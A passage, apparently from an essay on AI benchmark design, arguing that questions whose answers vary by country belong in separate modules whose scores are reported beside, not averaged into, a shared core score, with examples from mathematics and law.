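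Developers may wrongly treat the core as the real test and the modules as extras. Removing every question that works differently between countries makes scores easier to compare, but partly because it removes local expertise from the test. It can also change which model scores highest, as the reversals found by Zheng and Yang suggest. Questions that fail the screening because local practice differs should move into a module, and developers should publish the module scores next to the core score without averaging them.

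The size of the core will vary by field. In mathematics the core could be almost the whole test. In law it might include little more than reading a statute that the question supplies, and most of what a client pays a lawyer to know would be in the modules.
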